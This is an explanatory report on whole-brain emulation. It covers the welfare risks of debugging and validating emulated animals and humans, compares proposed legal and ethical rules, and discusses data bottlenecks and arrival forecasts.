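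One Reddit user suggested that the virtual fly was being tortured, and someone else felt sorry enough for it to build a fly heaven with meadows and endless fruit trees. Al Bayan's *ذبابة أسيرة الإنترنت.. تلعب وتُعاقب ثم تذهب إلى العمل* calls "torture" a tempting word but rejects it, comparing the connectome to a metro map that shows the lines and stations but not the passengers. That comparison works well for a file on a disk but less well for a running program. The newspaper's stronger argument about a running program is how much of a living brain the programmers left out or invented.

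Webb (2026), in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, thinks the simulated fly is unlikely to be sentient but has "a nagging feeling of wrongness" about the experiments. He attributes this feeling to a lack of respect, and asks what people will do when the connectome comes from a cat or a human baby. He wouldn't stop the experiments. Like Sandberg's worry about pinching an emulated mouse's tail, his concerns the habits of the people involved, so it would remain even if the fly were proven to feel nothing.

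Confident denials of suffering have a poor record. Weir recalls in *What It's Like To Be A Worm* that before the 1980s, surgeons commonly operated on newborn babies without anaesthetic, partly because they assumed that babies felt no meaningful pain. Surges of stress hormones in the babies' blood helped change their minds. There is no comparable evidence that the Doom fly suffers, and the chance that it does looks minute.

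### Debugging a nearly finished brain

Nobody has yet debugged an emulation complete enough to raise serious welfare concerns. But debugging may be the worst stage for an emulation's welfare, even though a finished emulation is more likely to have experiences.

A faithful emulation of a healthy mouse would spend much of its time in states that a healthy mouse can tolerate, but a faulty one might not. For example, if the wiring is right but the neurons that end a fear response have the wrong parameter values, the emulation might stay terrified after the threat has gone, when a real mouse would calm down. In a living body, extreme states tend to end because cells run short of energy or the animal collapses. A program has no such limit unless somebody writes one, so an emulation could stay in a state that no living brain could sustain.

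Debugging an emulation can prolong the harm a fault causes. Engineers often save a program's state just before a fault appears, then rerun the next few seconds with one change each time. Doing this to an emulation could put it through the same distressing moment hundreds of times. Engineers might also misjudge whether it is in distress, because a fault in the motor system could hide the usual signs or produce them when there was no distress.

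Errors in neuromodulation seem especially risky. Zanichelli and colleagues say that measurements of neuromodulators are still sparse, so modellers will have to guess many of the values. Psychiatric drugs change brain chemistry in ways that can greatly alter mood while leaving movement and perception largely intact. An emulation with the wrong neuromodulator values might likewise pass simple behavioural tests but feel dreadful.

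A badly broken model, however, may not be conscious. People usually lose consciousness during a generalised seizure, when huge numbers of neurons fire together, and a model in a similar state may be just as unaware. If so, early debugging is fairly safe, and the danger comes later, when the model is good enough to have experiences but still has the wrong parameter values for fear or pain. The company in Bradley and Saad's example, which gets a human emulation working by trial and error, would have to pass through this period.

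Researchers can diagnose some faults in a brain model without running it again. The Berkeley model failed to predict the role of a cell type called Usnea in feeding. The team suspected that Usnea uses neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the model left out. They tested this in live flies by reducing the activity, in Usnea cells, of a gene needed to process neuropeptides. This had the same effect as silencing Usnea, which supported their suspicion. The test avoided further model runs but required an experiment on live animals.

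### Long validation runs

Validation uses the best model a team has, which makes it the stage most likely to involve a welfare subject. It may also take a long time. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish models that learn over seconds, days and years. To check whether an emulated mouse remembers something after a week, researchers have to run it for a week of simulated time.

Small errors can build up over such a run. Lu and colleagues found that when they calculated their model in one-millisecond steps, the neurons' voltages after one second were about 5% off from those calculated in much finer steps, and the error tended to grow. An emulation that starts out healthy could drift into a state that its makers never tested.

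A long run need not be unpleasant. A good mouse emulation with food, company and somewhere to sleep might have a better life than a laboratory mouse. But a proper validation has to include situations that weren't used to fit the model, and some of the most informative ones are unpleasant. For example, researchers often test an animal's memory by pairing a sound with an electric shock. They could use mazes and food rewards instead, but then they wouldn't know whether the emulation reproduces fear correctly, which would be a serious gap in a model meant for testing anxiety drugs.

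## What rules have been proposed, and which stage would each one stop?

No law seems to protect a brain emulation for its own sake. Animal law covers only living animals, and the few statutes that deal with the legal status of AI deny it personhood. Rules that would do so are proposals, mostly from philosophers. They range from regulating an emulated mouse like a real one to banning anyone from running it before 2050.

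### Treating the copy like the original

Sandberg's principle of analogy would require the fewest new procedures. He wants researchers to assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and "treat it correspondingly", a phrase quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*. Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain* reports that the assumption holds only "absent countervailing evidence". Sandberg gave the magazine two examples of such evidence. If the model's electrical activity doesn't look like the real animal's, the copy isn't close. If the activity resembles an epileptic seizure, the model is probably not conscious, though he thought that case was getting closer to something worrying.

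This exception would probably allow the early rounds of fitting, when the model behaves very little like a brain. But a team can examine a model's activity only by running it, so the team can't use the exception to justify the first run in advance.

The best argument for the principle is that protecting a program that feels nothing leads only to some paperwork and a few abandoned experiments, while failing to protect one that does feel could mean torturing an animal many times over. The principle can also be applied without a theory of consciousness, because ethics committees already have rules about what a scientist may do to a mouse.

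In the talk covered by Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Sandberg suggested that researchers give virtual laboratory animals virtual painkillers and a good quality of life, which might mean making a dull environment more interesting. He also suggested that they consider whether switching an emulation off harms it. He told Ars Technica that virtual painkillers could be far better than real ones, because a programmer can leave out the signals that correspond to pain.

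Blocking an emulated mouse's pain would work well when a team is debugging how it walks. It wouldn't help a team that needs to know whether the mouse responds to pain correctly, and it wouldn't prevent fear or misery with other causes. The measures are also voluntary. *Can software suffer?* (2014), a press summary of the paper that proposed them, describes them as a task for the modellers.

### What European law would require

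The obvious way to give the principle legal force is to extend the law on animal experiments to emulations. The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010), as it stood at the end of 2020, covers live non-human vertebrates, including larvae that feed independently and mammalian foetuses in the last third of their development, and live cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid. It does not cover emulations. The European Commission can update most of the directive's annexes itself, but the list of animals is in the first article, so adding emulations would take new legislation.

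The European Union set a precedent for widening the list of protected animals when it included cephalopods because of scientific evidence that they can experience pain and distress. Sandberg would reverse the burden of proof by protecting an emulation until there is evidence that it can't suffer.

If legislators agreed with him and applied the directive to emulations unchanged, it would cover any experiment that might cause at least as much pain, distress or lasting harm as a skilfully given injection. Replaying ordinary sights and smells to a well-behaved mouse emulation might fall below that threshold. Experiments on a partly fitted emulation would be harder to exempt, because the definition includes experiments with unknown outcomes.

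Above the threshold, a team would need permission before it started. The authority would weigh the expected harm against the benefit and check that the team couldn't use fewer animals or gentler methods. It would have 40 working days (eight weeks) to decide after receiving a complete application, and could extend this once by up to 15 working days (three weeks) if the project was complex. An authorisation lasts up to five years and can cover a whole programme of experiments, so a fit with thousands of runs would need only one application.

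This system is less suited to debugging, because any project change that may harm the animals' welfare requires a new evaluation, and a team can't predict which faults it will find. If an emulated mouse unexpectedly got stuck in a state of terror, the team might have to apply again before deliberately reproducing the fault.

The directive also forbids any procedure likely to cause severe and long-lasting suffering that nobody can relieve, though a safeguard clause allows exceptions. Pausing the program would nearly always relieve an emulation's suffering, so this ban would mainly rule out long unmonitored runs.

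The directive's drafters never had to consider whether an emulation restored from a saved state to rerun a fault is the same animal or a new one. The directive normally forbids reusing an animal after a severe procedure, and allows reuse after a milder one only once the animal has fully recovered. If the restored emulation counts as the same animal, repeating severe distress would usually be illegal. If it counts as a new animal, every rerun adds to the number of animals used, which the team must keep to a minimum. Either reading would limit debugging more than it would limit a single long run.

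### From worm to human

Under these rules an emulated worm or fly would have no protection, because real ones have none. Ars Technica notes that even the strictest laboratory standards place few restrictions on work with invertebrates. Sandberg expected the earliest attempts to involve pond snails and fruit flies, according to Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one*. Neither is covered, so work on the Berkeley fly, Eon's fly and the fly that plays Doom could continue. Someone who thinks insects may feel pain will see this as a serious gap, but the gap comes from animal law, not from the principle itself.

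The larval zebrafish is the first animal the law would cover on the usual route to a human emulation. Zebrafish larvae begin to feed themselves at about five days old, roughly the age at which laboratories prefer to record their brains. An emulation of a seven-day-old larva would therefore need permission for any painful experiment, while one of a three-day-old larva generally wouldn't.

An emulated mouse would clearly qualify for protection in Europe. In the United States, the same principle could give it very little protection, because the Animal Welfare Act excludes rats and mice, the two species that researchers use most (Chomanski 2022, *Sims and Vulnerability*). If researchers emulated a monkey after the mouse and before the human, the European directive's stricter rules on primates would apply. The directive bars experiments on great apes except under its safeguard clause.

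The directive already applies to the real fish and mice that supply the data. Recording their brain activity usually needs authorisation. Killing an animal solely for its tissue must be done humanely but doesn't count as a procedure, so mapping a mouse brain without first recording its activity needs no project authorisation under the directive.

Under the principle, a human emulation would be covered by the rules for experiments on people. Those rules normally require consent, and an emulation can't consent to its own first run. The brain donor could consent beforehand, but if the emulation is a separate person, it is unclear why the donor's consent should be enough.

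Debugging would be harder still to justify. BioEdge quotes Sandberg's warning that if it would be wrong to let a biological patient in the same condition die, switching off the emulation would be wrong too. Failed versions might then accumulate as "patients" who use a lot of computing power and have no realistic chance of a cure. *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* raises an earlier obstacle by holding that creating a person is generally unethical if you expect their life not to be worth living. A team that expected its first dozen human emulations to be badly damaged would struggle to meet that standard.

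This could be softened, because a paused emulation isn't suffering, and Sandberg asked whether people might store one indefinitely. He also told Live Science that restoring an emulation from a backup doesn't seem as bad as death, since it loses only the memories formed after the backup. On that view, rerunning a few seconds of a person's life to find a fault might be tolerable if those seconds weren't painful and the person had agreed, but building a human mind by trial and error would not be.

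### Licences, lawsuits and hired protectors

Chomanski, a philosopher at Adam Mickiewicz University, thinks emulations would still be in danger even if engineers learned to prevent accidental suffering. An emulation needs somebody to keep its hardware running, and whoever controls the hardware can also change or erase the emulation. Unlike a small child, who is almost as helpless, an emulation would not outgrow this dependence.

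Chomanski uses a thought experiment to ask whether it is acceptable to create anyone in that position. A genie offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with good prospects, on condition that Balthasar will hold a device that can alter the child's mind or kill it. Balthasar may accept if he and everyone around him always act justly, but must refuse if they enjoy cruelty. Real people fall somewhere in between, so Chomanski thinks the answer depends on whether institutions can make it in people's interest to behave well.

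Chomanski rejects both leaving the work unregulated and banning it. A ban would give up whatever benefits emulations might bring, and could push the work into black markets run by unscrupulous people. The usual middle course would be to license the creators, inspect their work and punish abuse. Chomanski is sceptical of this because the regulators would be as imperfect as the scientists, and interested parties could gain influence over the licensing body. He cites studies that found child protective investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing, and says there is little solid evidence that research ethics boards protect research subjects. He objects on the same grounds to Sandberg's suggestion that human emulations should own the hardware they run on, or at least have legal protection for it, since somebody would have to enforce that too.

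For human emulations, he proposes competition instead. If they can earn money, they could pay agencies to protect them and switch agencies if the service was poor. They might also choose their citizenship, so that countries would compete for their taxes. An emulated dog can't sign a contract, so he would let outsiders sue on its behalf and keep part of the damages. He admits that this would give some people a financial interest in finding abuse, or even in abuse taking place, and suggests that firms selling liability insurance to the creators might limit the problem.

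The agencies' weakness is that they depend on an emulation that already works. A half-working emulation may need help most, but it can't hire an agency. By the time an emulation can earn a living and complain about its treatment, it is past the worst of the debugging. Chomanski mentions that if emulation preserves a person's identity, donors could hire an agency before their brains are scanned, which would help if the contract covered debugging.

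Lawsuits could start earlier, because a laboratory's logs might record exactly what it had done to an emulated mouse. But the plaintiff would have to persuade a court that the mouse could be harmed, and Chomanski concedes that it would be extremely difficult to establish that an animal emulation is conscious. A case about a worm would almost certainly fail. None of his proposals would stop a stage outright, though fear of being sued might make a company cautious about emulating a mouse.

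### A ban until 2050

*Artificial Suffering* (Metzinger, 2021) calls for a global ban until 2050 on all research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or "knowingly risks" producing it. The ban could end sooner, be narrowed or extend beyond 2050, depending on a continuing review of the evidence.

Metzinger argues that conscious programs could eventually outnumber people, so a mistake might irreversibly add a vast amount of suffering to the world. Scientists have no good theory of consciousness and no account of suffering that applies to both hardware and animals, so nobody can calculate the risk. He thinks it is unethical to run incalculable risks of that size. He also prioritizes reducing suffering over increasing happiness, so he gives the possible benefits less weight than Chomanski does.

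Gizmodo quotes an older argument of his that applies directly to debugging. He argued that nobody would allow scientists to engineer infants with mental deficits to study how they develop. The first conscious machines might be much like such infants, he said, because they would have all sorts of deficits, would feel them, and would have no representative on any ethics committee.

Chomanski reads arguments of this kind as applying to any method of creating conscious minds, including brain emulation, but the wording still leaves a lot unsettled. "Directly aims" depends on purpose, so a laboratory that mapped a mouse brain to build a conscious emulation might be breaking the ban, while one that made the same map to study epilepsy might not. "Knowingly risks" depends on what researchers believe, so a team convinced that no computer can be conscious could say that it wasn't knowingly risking anything,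 unless the law specified what it ought to have known. For a mouse or a human, a sensible regulator would stop whole-brain runs, including the later rounds of fitting, and allow models of single regions. For a worm or fly, a sensible regulator could either stop or allow whole-brain runs.

Metzinger also lists four conditions that he considers necessary for suffering. The system must be conscious, it must have a conscious model of itself, and it must be in a state it wants to end. It must also be unable to recognise the self-model as a model, so that it can't distance itself from the bad state. He argues that engineers could prevent suffering by blocking any one of these conditions. This might help designers of new AI, but it is little use to researchers emulating a brain, who are trying to copy whatever the brain does. If a mouse has a self-model, a system without one would no longer be an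 emulation of the mouse. The conditions could still help justify exempting worm emulations if biologists became confident that worms have no self-model.

*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) calls the argument unsound as it stands and says it rests on a category error. A more practical objection is that the ban might block some of the evidence needed to decide when to lift it, since Metzinger admits that the research needed to understand artificial suffering might be what first produces it. This objection has some force but isn't decisive, because scientists could go on studying consciousness in people and animals, where most of the evidence comes from.

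### Precautions in proportion to the risk

Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, takes a more flexible approach in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). He calls a system a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is sufficient to guide the design of precautions. He argues that candidates deserve precautions in proportion to the risk, as judged by panels of ordinary citizens informed by experts. For AI, he proposes licences, tied to a code of good practice, for companies whose work carries even a small risk of creating a candidate. He also wants regulators to act ahead of advances in the technology.

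Birch counts insects as candidates for sentience, so his framework could cover an accurate fly emulation, which European animal law would not. The framework suits a field that moves gradually from small brains to large ones, because the precautions can grow with the risk. But a laboratory can't know what it may do until a panel has decided, and panels in two countries might disagree about the same mouse emulation.

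In 2025 Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas published *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, a voluntary code with no legal penalty for ignoring it. It would allow organisations to develop conscious AI only if this helped people to understand AI consciousness or prevent AI suffering, and only with effective safeguards. They should also proceed in phases, and moving from worm to fish to mouse emulations would fit that requirement. On a strict reading, though, a conscious mouse emulation built purely to test drugs would not be allowed, because it would serve neither of the permitted purposes.

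Legislators have mostly tried to deny AI legal status. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 barred AI from legal personhood, and a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient. Such laws wouldn't stop any research. But if courts treated an emulation as AI, it couldn't own hardware or sign a contract with a protection agency, which would rule out two of the proposals for human emulations. Metzinger, who served on the European Commission's expert group on AI from 2018 to 2020, says the group deliberately removed the risk of artificial suffering from its final documents, mainly because industry lobbyists thought discussing long-term risks would hurt their marketing.

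### The rules compared

In the table, "conditional" means that work could continue with permission, a licence or safeguards, or at the risk of a lawsuit. "Scan" includes recording from living animals, and "fit" means fitting a whole brain at once. The entry for each proposal is a judgement about how a regulator would probably apply it.

| Rule | Status | Brain | Scan | Fit | Run | Debug | Validate |
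|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European animal-research directive | law | worm, fly, human | untouched | untouched | untouched | untouched | untouched |
| European animal-research directive | law | larval zebrafish, mouse | conditional | untouched | untouched | untouched | untouched |
| State bars on AI personhood | law in Idaho and Utah | all five | untouched | untouched | untouched | untouched | untouched |
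| Principle of analogy, through existing law | proposal | worm, fly | untouched | untouched | untouched | untouched | untouched |
| Principle of analogy, through European law | proposal | larval zebrafish, mouse | untouched | conditional | conditional | conditional | conditional |
| Principle of analogy, through rules on human research | proposal | human | untouched | conditional | conditional | stopped | conditional |
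| Lawsuits by outsiders | proposal | worm, fly | untouched | untouched | untouched | untouched | untouched |
| Lawsuits by outsiders | proposal | larval zebrafish, mouse | untouched | conditional | conditional | conditional | conditional |
| Protection agencies hired by the emulation | proposal | human | untouched | untouched | conditional | untouched | conditional |
| Moratorium until 2050 | proposal | worm, fly | conditional | conditional | conditional | conditional | conditional |
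| Moratorium until 2050 | proposal | larval zebrafish, mouse, human | conditional | stopped | stopped | stopped | stopped |
| Birch's licences | proposal | all five | untouched | conditional | conditional | conditional | conditional |
| Butlin and Lappas's principles | voluntary code | all five | untouched | conditional | conditional | conditional | conditional |

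## Where are the bottlenecks now?

Most of the proposed rules would restrict running brain models but not collecting data, which is what the field most lacks. Zanichelli and colleagues found that computer memory and the links between chips still hold back models of mammal-sized brains, but that the shortage of measurements to build the models from is a more fundamental limit.

The worm is the clearest example. Biologists published its wiring in 1986, and a chip of that decade had several times the computing power needed to run a simple model of its 300 neurons. But nobody has produced a model that does everything a worm does. BAAIWorm, one of the most advanced attempts, was published in 2024. It covers 136 of the neurons and reproduces one behaviour, zigzagging towards a chemical. Researchers could check the simulated cells against electrical recordings for only five neurons, and they inferred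 the properties of the others from their functional groups.

The same shortage limits models that learn patterns from recordings without representing the biology. One group trained neural networks on the brain activity of 284 worms, and the networks could predict about 20 time steps ahead, each lasting less than a second. Predicting 180 steps would take about 30 times as much data, from roughly 8,400 worms.

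### How much of a brain can researchers record?

As of September 2025, nobody had recorded 90% of any animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution. The table gives the best coverage Zanichelli and colleagues found. The shares for the mouse and the human are the number of neurons recorded divided by the total.

| Animal | Neurons recorded at once | Share of all its neurons | Measurements per second |
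|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | about 150 | about half | 1 to 2 |
| Larval zebrafish | 70,000 to 80,000 | about 80% | about 1 |
| Mouse | about 1 million, all in the cortex | just over 1% | 2 |
| Human | about 100 | about one in 860 million | enough to catch single spikes |

Even a small brain can be hard to record. A crawling worm swings its head by nearly twice the head's width every second, and Schons says it can twist its body into shapes that no current tracking software can follow. In an adult fly, air-filled breathing tubes and fat deposits obscure the microscope's view of the brain. The zebrafish larva is easier to record because it is transparent and takes in oxygen through its skin, so researchers can hold its head in gel and keep it awake.

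Even the zebrafish recordings miss a lot of neural activity. Some of the fish's neurons fire in bursts of 40 or 50 spikes a second, and a microscope that measures each cell once a second can't separate those spikes. Using newer sensors that respond directly to voltage, one team recorded 25,000 to 33,000 neurons more than 200 times a second, but presented data from a single fish. Recordings are also short. The best-known zebrafish dataset covers about two hours, and no recording of any species lasts even a hundredth of the animal's life.

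### Why maps can grow and recordings probably can't

Preserved tissue does not have to be imaged quickly, so a laboratory can cut a brain into blocks, share them among many microscopes and take years over the imaging. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain in five years would require 40 to 50 of the fastest electron microscopes working in parallel. Imaging at that scale is limited by money and engineering, not by physics.

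Nobody can divide up a living brain in this way. Brain tissue scatters light, so a microscope can pick out individual cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres, and most of a mouse's brain lies deeper. Electrodes reach further down but damage the tissue they pass through. A complete recording would also need far more measurements. Schons assumes it would sample every neuron 200 times a second, which comes to 14 billion measurements a second for a mouse, about 7,000 times the 2 million a second that the million-neuron recording produced.

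Zanichelli and colleagues therefore see no foreseeable way to record every neuron in a mouse at a useful speed. The one exception they mention is "neural dust", tiny implanted sensors that they consider speculative. The prospects for humans are worse. The 100-neuron figure comes from patients who were already having brain surgery, in recordings that typically lasted 10 to 20 minutes.

A team might not need to record everything at once if it could combine recordings from many animals. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of 11 laboratories, recorded from 267 areas of the mouse brain by inserting probes 547 times in 115 mice. Pooling works only if data from one animal help to predict another's activity, and the evidence is mixed. A network trained on visual cortex recordings from eight mice made better predictions than networks trained on each mouse separately, but training a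 zebrafish model first on two other fish didn't improve it. Pooling could give modellers a good idea of how each type of neuron behaves, though most neurons in a mouse would still go unmeasured.

### Working out what a neuron does from its structure

Researchers who want to emulate a mouse may have a complete map of its brain but recordings from only a small fraction of it. They would have to infer most of the missing values from the map.

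Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning how brain structure relates to activity in small animals, where researchers can measure both. Software might learn from zebrafish how a synapse's size and receptors relate to its strength, then estimate the strength of a mouse synapse from an image. There is some evidence that this can work. In 2021 a group combined electrical recordings from slices of mouse cortex with electron microscopy and found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength.

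But strength is only one of the values a model needs. In one worm study, researchers activated individual neurons with light and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often didn't travel as expected from the wiring, because neurons also influence one another by releasing chemicals outside their synapses. Mouse brains contain 500 to 850 kinds of peptide, many of them signalling molecules, and researchers have sensors for only a few.

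Recordings alone may not identify the right values either, because different combinations can produce the same activity. A model can therefore match the data and still be wrong about how the brain works. Switching neurons on and off helps to rule out wrong combinations, but a fly has nearly 20 billion directed pairs of neurons. One proposal is to test only the pairs that share a synapse, about 0.01% of the total. This assumes that unconnected neurons have little direct effect on each other, which the worm study gives reason to doubt.

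Changes in synapses over time are even harder to model. A connectome shows synapses only as they were at death, and because mapping destroys the brain, nobody can map the same brain before and after an animal learns something. Modellers have rules for how synapses change. Under one well-known rule, a synapse gets stronger if the sending neuron fires a few hundredths of a second before the receiving one, and weaker if the order is reversed. Simple versions fail when neurons fire in rapid bursts. Changes that last for hours or days also depend on long chains of chemical reactions, which are difficult to follow in living tissue.

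An emulation with no rules for lasting change might behave convincingly for a few minutes, but it could not form new long-term memories. One with slightly wrong rules might start out well and gradually stop resembling the original animal. Schons calls inferring activity from structure speculative and is surprised that so few people work on it. He thinks a series of studies costing tens of millions of dollars could show what data a mammal project would need.

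### What forecasters expected in 2014

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, assumed that human emulation would arrive once computers, scanners and neuroscience were all ready. If computers were ready in 2040, scanners in 2035 and neuroscience in 2060, emulation would arrive in 2060. He didn't know these dates, so he drew them at random 100,000 times from ranges he considered plausible.

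For hardware, the program picked a level of biological detail, a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a future path for computing prices. In the program, serious work on scanning started within 30 years and then took about a decade, give or take a decade. The time needed for neuroscience, which meant turning a scan into a working model, had a much wider spread because Sandberg saw no good way to estimate it.

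He ran the model with two sets of historical data on computing and once more with a different assumption about how prices would fall. The dates apply only if emulation arrives.

| Computing assumption | Hardware last | Scanning last | Neuroscience last | Median arrival | Hardware never good enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer data, progress levels off | 56% | 8% | 35% | 2064 | 20% of scenarios |
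| Older data, progress levels off | 32% | 17% | 51% | 2059 | 51% of scenarios |
| Newer data, steady exponential progress | most | few | few | 2115 | none |

Much of the apparent difference between the first two rows in whether hardware or neuroscience matters more comes from leaving out the scenarios in which computing never becomes good enough. The percentages add up to about 100 without them. If those scenarios also count as hardware failures, hardware is the obstacle in about 65% of all scenarios with the newer data and 67% with the older.

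This result depends heavily on the assumption that progress levels off. In the model, the price of computing eventually stops falling, and no project ever has more than $1 billion to spend on it. Neither limit seems likely to last forever. Economies grow, and a permanent price floor would mean that growing a brain in a womb would always be cheaper than building a machine to do the same computation, even though nobody designed biological brains to compute cheaply. Sandberg accepted that a minimum price wasn't obvious and tried a version without one. This pushed the median back to 2115, because the steady curve followed the slow long-run trend in computing and missed the faster progress after 2000. A steeper curve would have made the date earlier and scanning and neuroscience more important.

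Sandberg warned that the model mostly combined his own guesses and that readers should be very skeptical of its predictions. The model also left out feedback between scanning and neuroscience, though better scans would probably speed up neuroscience.

A model with three technologies can also leave out a slower prerequisite that could hold up everything else. Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, argued that emulation depends on a network of technologies and that most forecasts consider only a fraction of it. He thought forecasters could find bottlenecks even with rough data, if they described the network in enough detail. Sensors for signalling chemicals look like a good candidate for such a bottleneck today. They would be easy to overlook in a forecast about scanners and computers, but a model of fear or hunger may be impossible without them.

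### What has changed since then

The hardware for a simple human-sized model now exists. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a cluster of 100,000 chips, built by the AI company xAI, that could in theory do ten times as many calculations per second as Schons thinks such a model needs, though moving data would slow it down. But there is no human connectome to run on it, so in the scenarios where a simple model is good enough, hardware is no longer the last technology to arrive.

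Computing would be the main bottleneck again if an emulation had to track individual molecules. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) estimated that a human emulation would need between 10<sup>15</sup> and 10<sup>30</sup> calculations a second, depending on how much biological detail it had to include. Nobody has narrowed this range much.

Scanning has been roughly what Sandberg expected, an engineering problem that more funding helps solve. His model did not list recording living brains separately. It belongs under neuroscience with the validation methods he listed there, and the 2025 findings suggest that this group deserves more weight than he gave it. For a mouse or a human, the last step to be ready may well be setting a model's parameter values without having measured them.

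### When might emulations arrive?

In 2026, Schons estimated that researchers could have an accurate, well-tested emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons between 2029 and 2034, for around $100 million. If that succeeds, he thought a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

He describes these numbers as optimistic, and his error bars are very wide. The costs could easily be ten times higher. A mouse emulation could take ten years longer and a human one 20 to 50 years longer, which would put human emulation anywhere from the late 2040s to the late 2090s. The estimates are informed guesses based on technological trends and conversations with experts rather than a formal model.

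The estimate for small brains deserves the most confidence, because researchers have already mapped the fly's wiring and can record most of a zebrafish larva's brain. The human date depends on two earlier successes and on an inference method that hardly exists, so it is better read as a claim that human emulation is plausible this century than as a forecast for the 2040s.

Schons doubts that AI will shorten these timelines as much as some people expect. Software already does much of the tracing, but the project has dozens of steps that depend on one another, and many involve handling tissue. Faster computers don't speed up steps like staining. This argument is strong for recording and mapping but weaker for inferring values from structure, where much of the work is pattern-finding that AI does well if someone has collected the measurements it needs to learn from.

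### Money and people

Schons says the main limits on emulating small brains are funding and a few missing technical breakthroughs. His $100 million would pay for a production line to record and scan the whole brains of several insects or fish, one after another. The zebrafish project that recorded and scanned one animal's brain had cost more than $10 million since 2019, though he expects later ones to be much cheaper.

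Governments already spend sums of this size on brain research. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) committed $150 million over five years to 11 projects on brain wiring. But this money supports mapping, the part that already scales best, and it has become less dependable. The Transmitter's *The state of neuroscience in 2025* (2025) found that NIH funding for neuroscience more than doubled between 2008 and 2024, but that the US government was now cancelling grants and awarding fewer new ones. These cuts appear to have affected a $33 million project led by Harvard to map 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, although the technical work seemed to be continuing without NIH support.

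The workforce is tiny and scattered. Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, and Zanichelli and colleagues count at most about 5,000 more in neighbouring areas of neuroscience, hardware and software. Many groups study the worm, but none has all the skills needed to emulate it, and they collect data in different formats. This is partly why Zanichelli and colleagues want new research organisations dedicated to emulation, which could plan experiments around the data needed to build a model.

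Lack of money probably causes more delay now than lack of people, since a well-funded project could recruit from those 5,000. But a shortage of people takes longer to fix, because some of the necessary skills take years of practice, while a laboratory can order a microscope as soon as a grant arrives. The Transmitter reported that neuroscientists were especially worried about how the cuts would affect young researchers. If many of them leave, the field could lack skilled people long after the funding returns.

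### Which of these would a rule on running emulations touch?

A restriction on running emulations wouldn't directly slow recording, mapping or proofreading. It wouldn't cancel any grants, but investors might hesitate to pay for a mouse map if they expected a ban on using it.

Welfare restrictions on whole-brain runs would affect only part of the work on inferring function from structure. Researchers can test whether a synapse's size predicts its strength by measuring real synapses in a slice of tissue, without running a model. They can also test a method on a single circuit against recordings held back for testing. But they need a whole-brain run to find out whether millions of inferred values work together, since small errors that don't matter in one circuit could add up across a brain. They also need one to learn which biological details they can safely leave out.

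Welfare restrictions are most likely to delay work on modeling how synapses change over hours and days. A team can check a model of a single synapse in a dish, but only long validation runs can show whether an emulated animal learns and remembers normally. Most of the proposed welfare rules would restrict such runs for an emulated mouse.

The delay from welfare restrictions depends as much on the species as on the stage of research. Researchers plan to learn how to infer function from structure in worms, flies and zebrafish larvae. Extending European animal law to emulations would affect only the zebrafish work, while a broad moratorium could stop the work on all three. A rule that exempted brains with fewer than a million neurons would hardly affect today's bottlenecks. It would start to delay research once somebody had a mouse connectome and a method good enough to fill in its missing values.

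## Would limits on running also slow scanning and recording?

A limit on running brain models wouldn't stop anyone from slicing tissue or recording a fish's brain activity, but it could still delay that work. Researchers don't yet know which details of a brain an emulation needs, and they expect to find out largely by running models that fail. Without those runs, the next scan might have to wait, or it might go ahead and miss something important.

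### What a failed run reveals

Zanichelli and colleagues recommend a "detail-first" strategy. Researchers would study the worm, the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish thoroughly, collecting brain activity, wiring and molecular data from the same individuals, then build emulations to see which details matter. The disputed details include gap junctions (direct electrical links between neurons), particular proteins, and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. If a zebrafish emulation worked just as well without glia, a mouse project might risk leaving them out, but if the emulation failed without them, the mouse project would have to budget for them from the start.

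Something like this has already happened on a small scale. When the Berkeley fly model made a wrong prediction about Usnea cells, the error led the team to neuropeptides that the model lacked.

Which details matter may also depend on the emulation's task. In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ran models based on fly wiring, removing different neurons each time to see whether the model could still do its task. In the model, 148 neurons were enough to simulate walking, but removing any one of three particular neurons made the circuit fail. When the group changed only the task, the best solutions they found shared just three of 11 neurons that the search was free to remove. These results come from simulations and may not hold for living flies. But they suggest that testing a model on walking won't reveal everything a model of courtship or fear would need, so the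 detail-first strategy would take many runs and many kinds of behaviour.

### The cost of an incomplete scan

Scanning destroys the brain, so a team may not be able to add a molecular label that it left out. Some electron microscopes shave off the surface of the tissue after each image, leaving nothing to re-examine. Others keep the slices, but by then the heavy metals and resin have usually made them unsuitable for antibody labeling. With expansion microscopy, technicians can often wash out one set of dyes and apply another, provided the gel still holds the protein they want to see.

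Schons says an accurate model of a neuron's activity may need hundreds of molecular labels rather than a few. A team that had planned for five might then have to start again with another animal. He expects later mouse connectomes to be much cheaper than the first, so starting again wouldn't end the project, but it would be a serious setback and could take years. Repeating a human scan would cost tens of billions, and scanning a different brain wouldn't work if the aim was to copy a particular person.

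Mistakes in recording are just as permanent. Suppose researchers record an animal's neural activity with a slow sensor and then scan its brain. If the emulation turns out to need the timing of individual spikes, they can't recover it from the preserved tissue.

### Waiting for a demonstration

Funders may wait too, since someone asked for a billion dollars could reasonably want to see a working fish emulation first. Schons's budget for a mouse emulation already assumes success with a smaller brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues think validated small-brain emulations will be important for justifying large investments in mammals.

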